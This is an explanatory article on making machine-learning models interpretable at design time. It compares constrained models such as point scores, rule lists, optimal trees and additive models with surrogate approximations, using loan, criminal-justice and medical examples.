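# Explaining machine-learning models at design time: constrained models and simpler approximations

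## Two ways to make a model explainable before it is used

Machine learning produces a decision rule from past cases instead of having a programmer write it. Lenders use such rules to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and American courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Many of these rules are too complicated for anyone to read. A developer who expects people to ask for explanations can prepare in one of two ways before the system goes into use. The first is to train a constrained model, also called an "inherently interpretable model" or "glass box". The developer limits the model's form, for example to a few rules or a sum of separate terms, so that people can read how it reaches a result. The second is to train a complex model and then fit a surrogate, which is a simpler model that describes the complex one by approximating its outputs.

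### A loan model and the black box

A lender, for example, has records of past loans. Each borrower's record contains features, which are facts known at the time of application, such as income, existing debt and missed payments. It also contains a label, the outcome the lender wants to predict, which here is whether the borrower repaid. In training, a learning algorithm searches for a function that turns the features into the labels with few mistakes. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, write the algorithm itself as a function that takes a table of features and labels and returns a predictor. The lender gives the predictor a new applicant's features and gets a prediction. Because a predictor can do well on its training records by memorising them, the lender holds some records back as test data and counts the mistakes there.

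*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) separates two meanings of "black box": a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, as most deep neural networks are, and a function that its owner keeps secret. COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of re-arrest that American courts consult on bail and parole, is a black box in at least the second sense, because outsiders know that it takes more than 130 inputs but do not have the formula. Disclosing a formula ends the secrecy but does not make a complicated function easier to understand. A bank that trains its own model faces only the problem of complexity, while a bank that buys scores from a vendor may face both.

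### One class of readable models, two targets

In this section, *G* is the class of models that the intended reader can follow. Depending on the reader, it might contain all decision trees up to a certain depth, or all weighted sums of at most ten features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a weighted sum stops being readable once hundreds or thousands of features contribute to the result, even though anyone can look up each weight.

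Write $x_i$ for the features of borrower $i$, $y_i$ for the label, and $\ell$ for a loss, a number that grows as two values differ. To build a constrained model, the developer looks for the member of *G* that best predicts the labels:

$$g_{\text{constrained}} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \sum_i \ell\big(y_i,\, g(x_i)\big)$$

To build a surrogate, the developer first trains a complex model $f$ without regard to *G*, and then looks for the member of *G* that best reproduces the outputs of $f$:

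$$g_{\text{surrogate}} = \arg\min_{g \in G} \sum_i \ell\big(f(x_i),\, g(x_i)\big)$$

The formulas differ only in that the second has $f(x_i)$ in place of $y_i$. Either can include a term that penalises complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights. Ribeiro and colleagues write this term as $\Omega(g)$.

A made-up example with five borrowers shows how much that one symbol matters. In it, *G* contains only rules of the form "predict default at *k* or more missed payments".

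| Borrower | Debt as share of income | Missed payments | What happened (*y*) | Complex model (*f*) | Constrained model (*k* = 3) | Surrogate (*k* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | repaid | repay | repay | repay |
| B | 45% | 0 | defaulted | default | repay | repay |
| C | 30% | 3 | defaulted | default | default | default |
| D | 25% | 2 | repaid | default | repay | default |
| E | 35% | 1 | repaid | repay | repay | repay |

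The same data and class of models yield different rules depending on the target. The best rule for predicting the labels sets *k* at 3 and is right for four borrowers out of five, while the best rule for predicting the outputs of *f* sets *k* at 2 and matches *f* for four out of five.

The test of a constrained model is accuracy, the share of cases in which its prediction matches what happened in the world. The test of a surrogate is fidelity, the share of cases in which its output matches the output of *f*. Guidotti and colleagues note that the calculation is the same for both, with the black box's predictions replacing the true labels when measuring fidelity. For borrower D, the surrogate and *f* make the same wrong prediction, which raises the surrogate's fidelity and lowers its accuracy.

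A surrogate fitted to *f* can also disagree with it, as happens with borrower B. The lender always acts on the output of *f*, so it refuses B. The surrogate predicts that B will repay, so a loan officer could not use it to explain the refusal. A constrained model cannot disagree with the decision in this way, because the lender acts on it directly. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, an account of a 2022 panel at the University of Toronto, draws a similar contrast between readable models that replace the black box for good and those that work in tandem with it while the black box still makes the predictions.

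In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik measured both accuracy and fidelity on real data in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. They trained neural networks on the records of 303 heart patients, then fitted decision trees to the networks' outputs with an algorithm they named TREPAN. On test data, the networks were right 84.5% of the time. The trees agreed with the networks on 94.1% of cases (their fidelity) and were right on 81.8% (their accuracy). Trees that a standard algorithm fitted directly to the labels were right on 71.0%, and another algorithm, which used the same richer kind of branching as TREPAN, reached 74.6%. A hospital that liked the extracted tree could therefore discard the network and use the tree. The tree would then be a constrained model that had been trained on a network's outputs, and its accuracy would matter more than its fidelity. It would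 no longer be a surrogate, because a surrogate describes another model that is still used to make the decisions.

### Matching outputs and matching reasons

Fidelity measures only how well outputs match. Faithfulness is stricter. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Inferring faithfulness from high fidelity requires a further assumption, which they state explicitly, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.

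Rudin gives an example in which that assumption fails. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race, and in the American data both features are correlated with race. A surrogate could therefore closely match such a model with a rule that predicts arrest because the person is black, which would misdescribe the model's calculation. Similarly, the surrogate in the loan table uses missed payments and matches *f* four times in five, but *f* might instead use a feature correlated with missed payments, such as time in the current job.

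Jacovi and Goldberg also distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. If it is plausible but unfaithful, that may be the worst case, because the judge has no cue to doubt it. They also consider the inherent interpretability of a constrained model "merely a claim that needs to be verified". Verifying it is trivial for a tree with six branches but far from trivial for a neural network in which the developer has constrained only one layer. Because any approximation loses information, they expect no explanation of a complex model to be faithful everywhere, and they would rather researchers measured degrees of faithfulness than classified explanations as faithful or unfaithful.

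### The whole model or one case

A global surrogate approximates *f* for all inputs. A local surrogate approximates it only near a single case, so the developer gives each example in the sum a weight that shrinks with its distance from that case. Local approximation is easier because a function that is highly nonlinear over the whole population of borrowers may be nearly linear around one of them. But what is true near one case may not be true overall. Missed payments may matter most across all applicants, while debt matters most for people who resemble B. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore warn that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity. They add that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. That holds if the match is perfect, but a surrogate that agrees with *f* on 95% of all applicants may have most of its errors among people like B.

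In a constrained model such as a decision tree, the complete tree explains the model, and the path an applicant takes from the root to a leaf explains that applicant's result.

### Why a surrogate is a design-stage choice

Surrogates and related methods are usually called "post hoc" explanations because they come after training, which can still be before the system is used. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, define post hoc explanations as those that developers create after training a model they built without regard for explanation. Before the first real applicant, the developer still has to decide which class *G* to use, which cases to fit the surrogate on, and how much fidelity is enough. Guidotti and colleagues also ask whether the person fitting the surrogate can query the black box at will or has only a fixed set of its past decisions.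 A lender that buys its model has to settle this in the contract. The lender can't fit a local surrogate for a given applicant until that person applies, but it can choose the method and try it on test cases well before.

Ribeiro and colleagues show that an early trial can expose a model's reliance on irrelevant features. They fitted local surrogates to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The words that most influenced one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts had the same headers, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

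Many companies end up using a surrogate without ever comparing it with a constrained model. Madsen and colleagues observe that industry, including loan assessment, mostly uses off-the-shelf models and considers interpretability later. By then, switching to a constrained model would mean starting again.

### Three things that people call an explanation

If the lender refuses an applicant and someone asks for an explanation, the lender might describe how the model works, for example that missed payments weigh most and that debt starts to count above 40% of income. It might explain this one decision by saying that the applicant missed three payments last year. Or it might explain why it built the system and uses it as it does. That would cover why the model predicts default rather than, say, hardship to the borrower, which features the lender allowed, where it set the cut-off and what alternatives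 it rejected.

Constrained models and surrogates describe only the model and its individual decisions. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that the reasons for the design matter more, and that they are always available because people made the design choices. In his example, a credit model could well learn that the quality of a borrower's clothing correlates with income and so with repayment. A readable model would show the weight on clothing, but not why anyone allowed clothing as an input. Kroll holds that the lender's review should reject such a model, since nice clothes do not make a person creditworthy. Rudin draws a related distinction between explaining how a model works, which is what explanation means in this field, and explaining how the world works.

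People who ask for explanations want them for different kinds of work.

- Developers want to find faults while they can still repair them. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical data set in which the patient's ID number was heavily correlated with the diagnosis, a leak that would be very hard to spot in raw predictions and easy to spot in a list of influential features.
- Operators, such as loan officers, have to decide when to rely on an output. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, list what such a user asks: why this result and not another, when the system succeeds and fails, how to correct an error. An operator also needs to know what the model leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so that a judge must add it by hand, and that many judges may not know this.
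- The person affected wants to correct a wrong entry or contest the result. American credit law, as Kroll mentions, gives borrowers notices that serve this purpose.
- Auditors look for patterns across many decisions, such as a higher rate of wrongful refusals in one group, which no account of a single refusal can reveal.
- A court has to assign responsibility. For that it needs the record of who set the requirements and on what grounds, along with any account of the model.

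The reader's time and training also matter. Guidotti and colleagues observe that a loan procedure allows time for a long, thorough explanation, while an imminent disaster does not. Some readers may not want to know how the model works. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, doctors and patients often want to know that the model has been adequately tested and behaves reliably. Boris Babic, one of the panellists, compared this with prescription drugs, which people take without knowing the biochemistry because they trust the regulatory process.

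### From rule extraction to Rudin

Early AI systems worked by explicit logical steps and could print a trace of them, though Gunning and Aha judge that these traces fell short of what users needed. Neural networks had no such trace, and in the 1990s researchers developed methods for extracting rules from them. One was TREPAN, by Craven and Shavlik, who started from a network because on many problems networks predicted better than the readable models of the day. Ribeiro and colleagues revived the approach in 2016 with LIME, a method that fits a local surrogate to any classifier. The same year DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, issued a call for proposals titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. The four-year programme began in May 2017 with eleven teams building explainable systems. Its strategies included constrained models, surrogates (under the name "model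 induction") and changes inside deep networks. Its best-known graph plots learning methods by performance against explainability, with the most accurate the least explainable. Gunning and Aha call the graph notional, and Rudin objected that it was not based on data. In her paper, which circulated in 2018 and appeared in a journal in 2019, she argues that readable models need not be less accurate and that surrogates cannot have perfect fidelity. For high-stakes decisions, she wants developers to stop explaining black boxes and build constrained models from the start.

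## Building a model within constraints

Rudin's advice to build constrained models from the start leaves open what to constrain. For tabular data, whose columns stand for things like age or income, developers mostly use small whole-number weights, short lists or trees of rules, fixed directions of effect, or sums of separate curves. (Images and text have no such columns, and developers there may instead pass the prediction through a layer of named concepts.)

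Most of these constraints make training harder. An ordinary training algorithm lowers the loss by changing each weight a little at a time. If a weight must be a whole number, or a rule is either in the list or out of it, small changes are impossible, and the algorithm has to search among separate candidate models.

### Point scores

A point score adds or subtracts a few points for each fact about a case and converts the total into a risk. People made such scores by hand long before machine learning. In 1928 Ernest Burgess gave prisoners between 0 and 21 points to predict whether they would succeed on parole. Rudin mentions that Burgess's criteria included being a "recent immigrant" and a "ne'er do well". Doctors use hundreds of such scores today. For CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in patients with an irregular heartbeat, a panel of experts chose to give two points for an earlier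 stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more.

A lender's score might give two points for a late payment, two for using more than 80% of the available credit, and one for an account less than two years old. It could convert the total into a risk of default with the formula

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,3-\text{score}}}$$

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
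|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |

An applicant with a late payment and a one-year-old account has three points and a risk of 50%. Without the late payment, she would have one point and a risk of 12%, which she can work out in her head from the table. Each point multiplies the odds of default by *e*, or about 2.7, so a late payment, which adds two points, multiplies them by about 7.4.

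Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, present an algorithm, RiskSLIM, that chooses the features and their points together from data. It solves

$$\min_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i\,s(x_i)}\big) + C\,\|w\|_0, \qquad w_j\in\{-5,-4,\dots,5\}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the sum of the points $w_j$ plus a constant (−3 in the lender's score), $y_i$ is +1 for a borrower who defaulted and −1 for one who repaid, and $\|w\|_0$ is the number of features with non-zero points. The developer sets $C$, the penalty for including one more feature. The logarithm, called the logistic loss, is large for confident mistakes. A borrower who defaults adds about 3 to the sum of losses if the predicted risk was 5%, but only 0.13 if it was 88%. Minimising this loss tends to produce calibrated risks, meaning that about 27% of borrowers with a predicted risk of 27% default.

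Fitting ordinary weights and then rounding them to whole numbers can distort a model. *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of the weights 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15, which round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The first feature, which had a much larger weight than the next two, now counts the same as they do, and the last three drop out of the model. The weights were also too small before rounding, because the usual way of removing features is to penalise the size of all weights, which shrinks the useful ones too. Ustun and Rudin add that rounding can spoil calibration in ways that are difficult to repair.

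Twenty candidate features with eleven possible point values each allow 11²⁰ scores, or about 7 × 10²⁰, which is too many to try one by one. RiskSLIM avoids trying most of them by using branch and bound. It takes a region of candidates, such as all scores that give a late payment between 0 and 5 points, and solves an easier version of the problem. This version allows fractional points and replaces the loss curve with straight lines that lie below it. Its minimum is a lower bound on the objective of every whole-number score in the region. If the bound is no lower than the objective of the best score found so far, the algorithm discards the region. Otherwise it splits the region, say into scores that give a late payment at most one point and scores that give it at least two, and repeats the calculation for each part. Once no region is left, the best score found is provably the best on the training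 data.

That proof is useful when a score performs badly. A developer who rounded by hand can't tell whether the rounding or the constraints caused the poor performance. If the score is proven optimal, the constraints are responsible, and the developer can loosen one and measure the gain. The method also accepts requirements specific to the application. For example, a lender could require between five and ten features, allow at most three age thresholds, or forbid negative points for missed payments.

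Finding the optimal whole-number weights can take hours. On 50,000 artificial cases with 20 features, RiskSLIM came within 10% of the best possible objective in 9 minutes but needed 234 minutes to find the optimum. When Liu and colleagues gave it 15 minutes on a credit data set from FICO, it ran out of time on every score with more than one feature. Their own algorithm, FasterRisk, finishes within minutes but doesn't prove that its result is optimal. It first finds fractional weights, adding one feature at a time and keeping the ten best partial models at each step. Then it multiplies the weights by a constant before rounding them. With a multiplier of 3.45, the six weights above become roughly 5, 3, 2.9, 1.6, 0.8 and 0.5, and round to 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which preserves their proportions far better than rounding them directly. This example simplifies the rounding, since FasterRisk rounds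 one weight at a time and chooses each step by its effect on the loss. The user still adds whole numbers, and only the table that converts scores into risks changes.

A lender may care less about the model's loss function than about the consequences of acting on the score. Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, optimise net benefit directly over a range of cut-offs. Net benefit counts the defaulters a cut-off catches and subtracts the good borrowers it refuses, weighted by an amount that depends on the cut-off. A lender who refuses everyone above a 20% risk implicitly treats one wrongful refusal as a quarter as bad as one missed default, because 0.2/0.8 is 0.25.

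Point scores have faults that no optimiser can remove. The lender's table gives an applicant with no other points a 5% risk if she uses 79% of her credit and a 27% risk if she uses 81%. Few people would believe that two percentage points of credit use make that much difference. The risk jumps because the score turns a continuous quantity into a yes-or-no fact. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes newer work that chooses the cut-offs and the points together, which can place the jump better but does not smooth it.

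Longer scores and awkward numbers are also harder to use at a hospital bedside. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) warns that adding terms such as +5 and −3 takes mental effort and may lead to errors under time pressure. A checklist that gives every item one point avoids this, but it can't give an earlier stroke more weight than diabetes. Another remedy is to use fewer rules. In *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) built scores with competitive predictions that needed on average 60% fewer rules on classification tasks than those of AutoScore, an established tool.

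### Rule lists and optimal trees

Point scores add up facts one by one, so they are a poor fit where a fact matters only in combination with another. Rules can express such combinations. A rule list is a series of "if, else if" statements in which the first matching rule decides. Rudin gives an example that an algorithm called CORELS produced from records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

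1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list fits on an index card, and anyone can test it on imagined cases. It predicts arrest for a man of 20 with no record and no arrest for a woman of 20 with three prior offences. When she turns 21, the prediction changes to arrest, even if nothing else has changed. A court could see exactly how the list reaches these predictions and object to any part of it.

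A decision tree asks a question at each branching point and gives its prediction at the end of each path, called a leaf. For both forms, Rudin describes the objective as the error rate plus a charge for size. For a tree this is

$$\frac{\text{number of errors}}{n}+\lambda\times\text{number of leaves}$$

Suppose a lender has 1,000 past loans and sets $\lambda$, the penalty per leaf, at 0.01. A tree with four leaves and 180 errors has an objective of 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22. A tree with eight leaves and 150 errors has an objective of 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.23, so the smaller tree is chosen despite making 30 more errors. The lender chooses $\lambda$ according to how much accuracy it will give up for a simpler tree. With $\lambda$ below 0.0075, the larger tree would be chosen.

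The size penalty also limits which patterns the tree can contain. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, an extra leaf improves the objective only if it corrects more than ten of the 1,000 cases. If the tree misjudges eight borrowers who share an unusual but genuine pattern, a leaf for them alone will never improve the objective. The lender would have to check small groups separately, because neither the objective nor the finished tree shows which patterns the penalty excluded.

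Finding the best tree is hard because the number of possible trees grows so fast. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 7,220 ways to fill a tree with two levels of questions, about 760 million for three levels and about 5 × 10¹⁸ for four. Standard algorithms such as CART, from 1984, therefore choose the best first question, then the best question for each branch, and never revise those choices. This can fail badly. Suppose borrowers default when exactly one of two conditions holds, and each combination of the two is equally common. Neither condition alone helps predict default, so a step-by-step algorithm has no reason to choose either, although together they would classify every case correctly. Rudin says such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate.

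CORELS finds the best rule list without going through every possible one, and GOSDT, an algorithm from 2020, does the same for trees. Both use bounds that follow from the objective. Suppose the search has already found the four-leaf tree with an objective of 0.22.

- A tree with 22 leaves has an objective of at least 0.22 even if it makes no errors, so the search can ignore every tree of that size or larger.
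- Suppose the search has fixed the left branch of a tree as a leaf with 190 errors and still intends to split the right branch. The finished tree will have at least three leaves and 190 errors, and so an objective of at least 0.19 + 0.03 = 0.22. The search can drop every possible completion at once.
- Some borrowers have identical features but different outcomes. If ten such borrowers repaid and four defaulted, every tree will get at least four wrong. If unavoidable errors of this kind add up to 60 across the data, the limit on useful trees falls from 22 leaves to 16.

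The algorithms also avoid repeating work. Asking about late payments and then about income groups the same borrowers together as asking in the opposite order, so an algorithm that stores its answer for that group has to solve the problem only once. According to Rudin, CORELS found the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

CORELS is optimal only in the sense that it looks for the best ordering of candidate rules that someone has already generated, so it can't correct a poor choice of age bands. Vidal and Ferry report that it can handle hundreds of thousands of cases but only a few features, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features. Later algorithms for trees relax some of these limits. STreeD extends the approach to a wider range of objectives and constraints, and another method handles numerical features with many possible cut-offs.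 SPLIT searches exhaustively near the top of the tree, where a bad question does the most harm, and chooses greedily near the leaves. It no longer guarantees the best tree, but it gets close much faster. Vidal and Ferry cite several studies in which optimal trees were a few percentage points more accurate on new data than greedy ones.

The main difficulty in reading a rule list is that the order of the rules matters. The rule about more than three prior offences applies only to people who did not match either of the two earlier rules. Someone who reads it alone will misjudge whom it affects, and the risk grows with every rule above it. For the same reason, someone reading a tree has to remember the whole path from the root.

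### Fixed directions of effect

A lender may not need to read the whole model if it can guarantee certain properties, for example that an additional missed payment never improves an applicant's result. A monotonic constraint guarantees this by requiring that, if two applicants differ only in their number of missed payments, the model gives the one with more missed payments an equal or higher risk. Training then minimises the usual loss over the models that satisfy this condition for every possible pair.

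For a point score, the developer only has to rule out negative points. Boosted trees, which are among the most accurate models for tabular data, need more care. Boosting starts with the same prediction for everybody. In each of hundreds or thousands of rounds, it fits a small tree to the remaining errors and adds a fraction of that tree's output to the prediction. If risk never falls with missed payments in any single tree, it can't fall in their sum either, so the training algorithm only has to enforce the constraint within each tree.

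XGBoost, a widely used boosting library, uses two steps to keep predicted risk from falling as missed payments rise. First, it rejects any split on missed payments that would give the side with more missed payments a lower risk. Second, it limits the outputs of later splits, which could otherwise undo the first step. Suppose a tree splits at two missed payments, with an output of 0.1 for borrowers with fewer and 0.5 for the rest, and then splits both sides by income. Low-income borrowers might get 0.6 on the side with fewer missed payments and 0.4 on the other, so more missed payments would lower their predicted risk. XGBoost prevents this by using the midpoint of the first two outputs, 0.3, as a limit. All later outputs must be at or below 0.3 on the side with fewer missed payments and at or above it on the other.

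The guarantee holds for every applicant, including those with combinations of features that never appeared in the data. No amount of testing could establish this. But the midpoint rule is stricter than necessary. Outputs of 0.35 and 0.4 for the low-income borrowers would also respect the constraint, but the algorithm can't produce them, so the model may be slightly less accurate.

A monotonic constraint fixes the direction of an effect but not its size, and a boosted model with a thousand monotonic trees is still unreadable. Rudin places such models at the lightly constrained end of a spectrum, far from models whose variables people can understand jointly. The constraint also holds only when all other inputs stay the same. A borrower who misses a payment may also close an account or take out another loan, and the combined effect could still be a lower predicted risk. The developer must also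 know the correct direction in advance, and the data can be misleading about it.

### Sums of curves

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(j,k)} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

The constant $\beta_0$ is the same for everyone. Each $f_j$ can have any shape, so risk might stay flat until debt reaches 40% of income and then rise steeply, instead of jumping once as it does in a point score. The last sum contains a few terms that each depend on two features. Statisticians have used such models since the 1980s, at first with smooth curves. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), which Microsoft Research developed, builds the curves from small trees instead. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes the main parts of the procedure.

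1. The algorithm starts with a constant prediction and calculates the error for each case.
2. It fits a small tree to those errors using only the first feature, say missed payments, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the curve for that feature.
3. It recalculates the errors, does the same with the second feature, and continues until every feature has had a turn.
4. It repeats the whole cycle many times. Because no tree has used more than one feature, all the trees for missed payments add up to a single curve, which the computer can store as a table.
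5. It selects pairs of features that would help to explain the remaining errors, and fits terms for those pairs in the same way.
6. It repeats the training on different subsamples of the data and averages the curves, which makes them less dependent on any one sample.

To make a prediction, the computer looks up one number per term and adds them. An applicant's score might start at a constant of −1.5, with +1.2 for three missed payments, +0.6 for debt at 45% of income, −0.2 for a long-standing job and +0.1 for the combination of debt and age. The total of 0.2 corresponds to a risk of 55%, and the contributions show exactly how the model calculated it.

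An EBM's choice of feature pairs is less reliable than the rest of the model. EBMs normally use FAST, a fast greedy method that considers only pairs. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking the combinations from a tabular foundation model, a large network already trained on many artificial tables. The method queries this black box to find which features it uses together, including groups of three, and adds the most frequent combinations to the EBM. On 79 small data sets, EBMs with these combinations ranked better on average than EBMs with pairs from FAST. The final model is still a sum of terms, and the black box is used only to choose which terms to include.

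Jia and colleagues also measured how much the selection depends on the sample. They had each method pick eight combinations from 500 cases and then from fewer. With 400 cases, FAST picked only 60% of the same combinations again, and their own method picked 75%. A lender who retrains an EBM on slightly different records may therefore get different pairs, and should be wary of treating the choice of pairs as a discovery about borrowers.

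### The asthma effect

The best-known argument for additive models comes from a study of pneumonia patients. In the mid-1990s, researchers in the United States trained several kinds of model to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the best predictions. But a rule-learning program, trained on the same records, produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

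Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule correctly described the records. Hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to send asthma patients home would have denied them the treatment that kept their risk low. The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern, and perhaps similar ones no one had noticed. They judged the network too dangerous to use and chose a less accurate logistic regression.

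Two decades later, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained an additive model with selected pairs of features on pneumonia records. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but this time its effect was a separate term that doctors could see. They could set it to zero or replace it with a value from medical knowledge without changing the other terms.

As with the newsgroup headers, test data would not have revealed this error, because the patients in the test set had received the same intensive care. A monotonic constraint would have prevented the effect, but only if the developers had thought of asthma beforehand. Deleting the asthma column before training may not fully remove the effect, because the model could learn part of it from other features that are common among people with asthma. It is safer to keep the column, so that its term captures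 the effect, and correct that term after training.

The method also depends on what the reader knows. Someone who did not know that asthma is dangerous would have seen nothing odd in the graph. Additive models let an expert catch errors that contradict established knowledge, but not errors that look plausible.

### Curves that are too irregular to check

A person can catch an error this way only if they can compare the curves with what they know. For a yes-or-no feature such as asthma, the term is a single number, but curves for continuous features can be much harder to judge. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that EBMs and similar models produce curves too jagged and too numerous for practitioners to check against knowledge of the field. In an EBM trained on the passengers of the Titanic, the curves for age and fare rise and fall irregularly. The pair terms add a set of maps, and Koike found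 the model as a whole hard to grasp even after cutting the number of pairs to a tenth of the default.

Zhao and Welsch (2026) make a related complaint in *FlagGAM* that flexible curves do not give doctors the kind of short rule they tell each other. Their model replaces each curve with a few thresholds. On records of patients with a liver disease, it flagged bilirubin of at least 5.94 mg/dL. Of the patients at or above that level, 58% were at the most advanced stage, compared with 35% overall. Simple thresholds are easy to misuse because they are easy to remember. The normal range for bilirubin ends at 1.2 mg/dL, so this threshold marks unusually sick patients and, as Zhao and Welsch stress, is not a guide to diagnosis.

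Koike keeps the curves but restricts their shape. In BAM, short for bivariate additive model, every term is a single hill or valley over two features. Its height at a given point is

$$f_k = a_k \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{h_1}{s_1}\right)^2+\left(\frac{h_2}{s_2}\right)^2\right]\right)$$

where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the distances from the centre along the hill's two axes. The widths $s_1$ and $s_2$ may differ between the two sides of the centre, so a hill can be steep on one side and gentle on the other. Eight numbers describe the complete term: one height, two coordinates for the centre, one angle and four widths. A negative height makes a valley.

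During training, BAM also selects which two features each hill uses. Each axis starts as a weighted mixture of all the features. The algorithm gradually concentrates the weights until one feature remains on each axis, fixes that selection, and then continues to adjust the hills. If both axes end up with the same feature, the term becomes an ordinary curve. The result depends on the random starting point, so Koike ran the training ten times and kept the version with the lowest training loss.

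On the Titanic data, three hills and a constant produce a readable model. One hill raises the chance of survival for women in first class, one lowers it for older passengers in third class, and one raises it for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. For one passenger, who died, the hills contribute 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097. Adding the constant of −0.010 gives about −1.92, which corresponds to a 13% chance of survival. Almost all of that sum comes from the map of age and class.

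Koike compared a version with 15 hills against other models on six data sets. The results for the first three are typical errors, so lower is better. The results for the other three are AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so higher is better.

| Data set | Linear model | EBM without pairs | BAM | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
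| California house prices (error) | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Bike rentals (error) | 141.9 | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
| White wine quality (error) | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| Titanic survival (AUC) | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Income above a threshold (AUC) | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

Koike concludes that BAM matches additive models without pairs and comes close to those with pairs. The first claim is roughly right, though BAM does far better than models without pairs on bike rentals, where combinations such as hour and type of day matter. The second claim overstates BAM's accuracy, since its error is about 27% larger than that of the EBM with pairs on house prices and a third larger on bike rentals. On diabetes, BAM does no better than a linear model, which is even easier to read. BAM's lead on the Titanic data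 means little, because results there varied by about 0.04 between different splits of only 712 passengers.

Koike measured accuracy but not whether people understand the hills better than the jagged curves. Fifteen maps are also a lot to keep in mind. Rudin cites the old finding that people can handle about seven items at once, and the Titanic example has only three. Koike shows that predictions generally improve as the number of hills increases, so a developer who wants a shorter model will usually have to accept less accurate predictions.

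The fixed shape can mislead. A Gaussian hill falls back towards zero on every side, so BAM can approximate a risk that keeps rising with each missed payment only by placing the top of the hill at or beyond the edge of the data. For applicants beyond the top, the predicted effect would shrink. Koike suggests monotonic functions as a possible alternative for future work. A model that permits only smooth hills will also hide real irregularities, such as a jump in risk that may occur at age 65 if a benefit starts then.

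### When features move together

Even a short model with smooth curves can mislead someone who reads it correctly. Suppose a lender records each applicant's total debt, *d*, and monthly repayments, *r*, both scaled so that the typical applicant has 1. Larger debts mean larger repayments, and the two numbers are equal for almost everyone, so the following three models make the same predictions for almost everyone.

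| Model | Typical applicant (*d* = 1, *r* = 1) | Applicant on a payment holiday (*d* = 2, *r* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5*d* + 0.5*r* | 1 | 1 |
| 2*d* − *r* | 1 | 4 |

A reader would conclude from the model *d* that repayments don't matter, from 0.5*d* + 0.5*r* that each feature matters moderately, and from 2*d* − *r* that higher repayments reduce the risk. Each conclusion follows from a correct reading of the formula, yet the three models fit the data equally well. The choice between them matters only for unusual applicants, for whom the predictions differ by a factor of four.

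Curves have the same problem, which statisticians call concurvity. If one feature follows another closely, the algorithm can add any amount to one curve and subtract it from the other without changing the predictions. The constraints discussed above handle this differently. A penalty for each additional feature favours the model *d* and makes repayments look irrelevant. An EBM adjusts the features in turn, in small steps, so it tends towards 0.5*d* + 0.5*r*. Liyanage and Thayasivam credit this procedure with reducing the effects of correlation. It does make the opposite signs of 2*d* − *r* less likely, but it also divides one strong effect between two curves that each look weak. Koike leaves the problem in BAM to future work. It appears in the Titanic model, where two of the three hills concern women, so a reader has to combine them to see how much sex matters.

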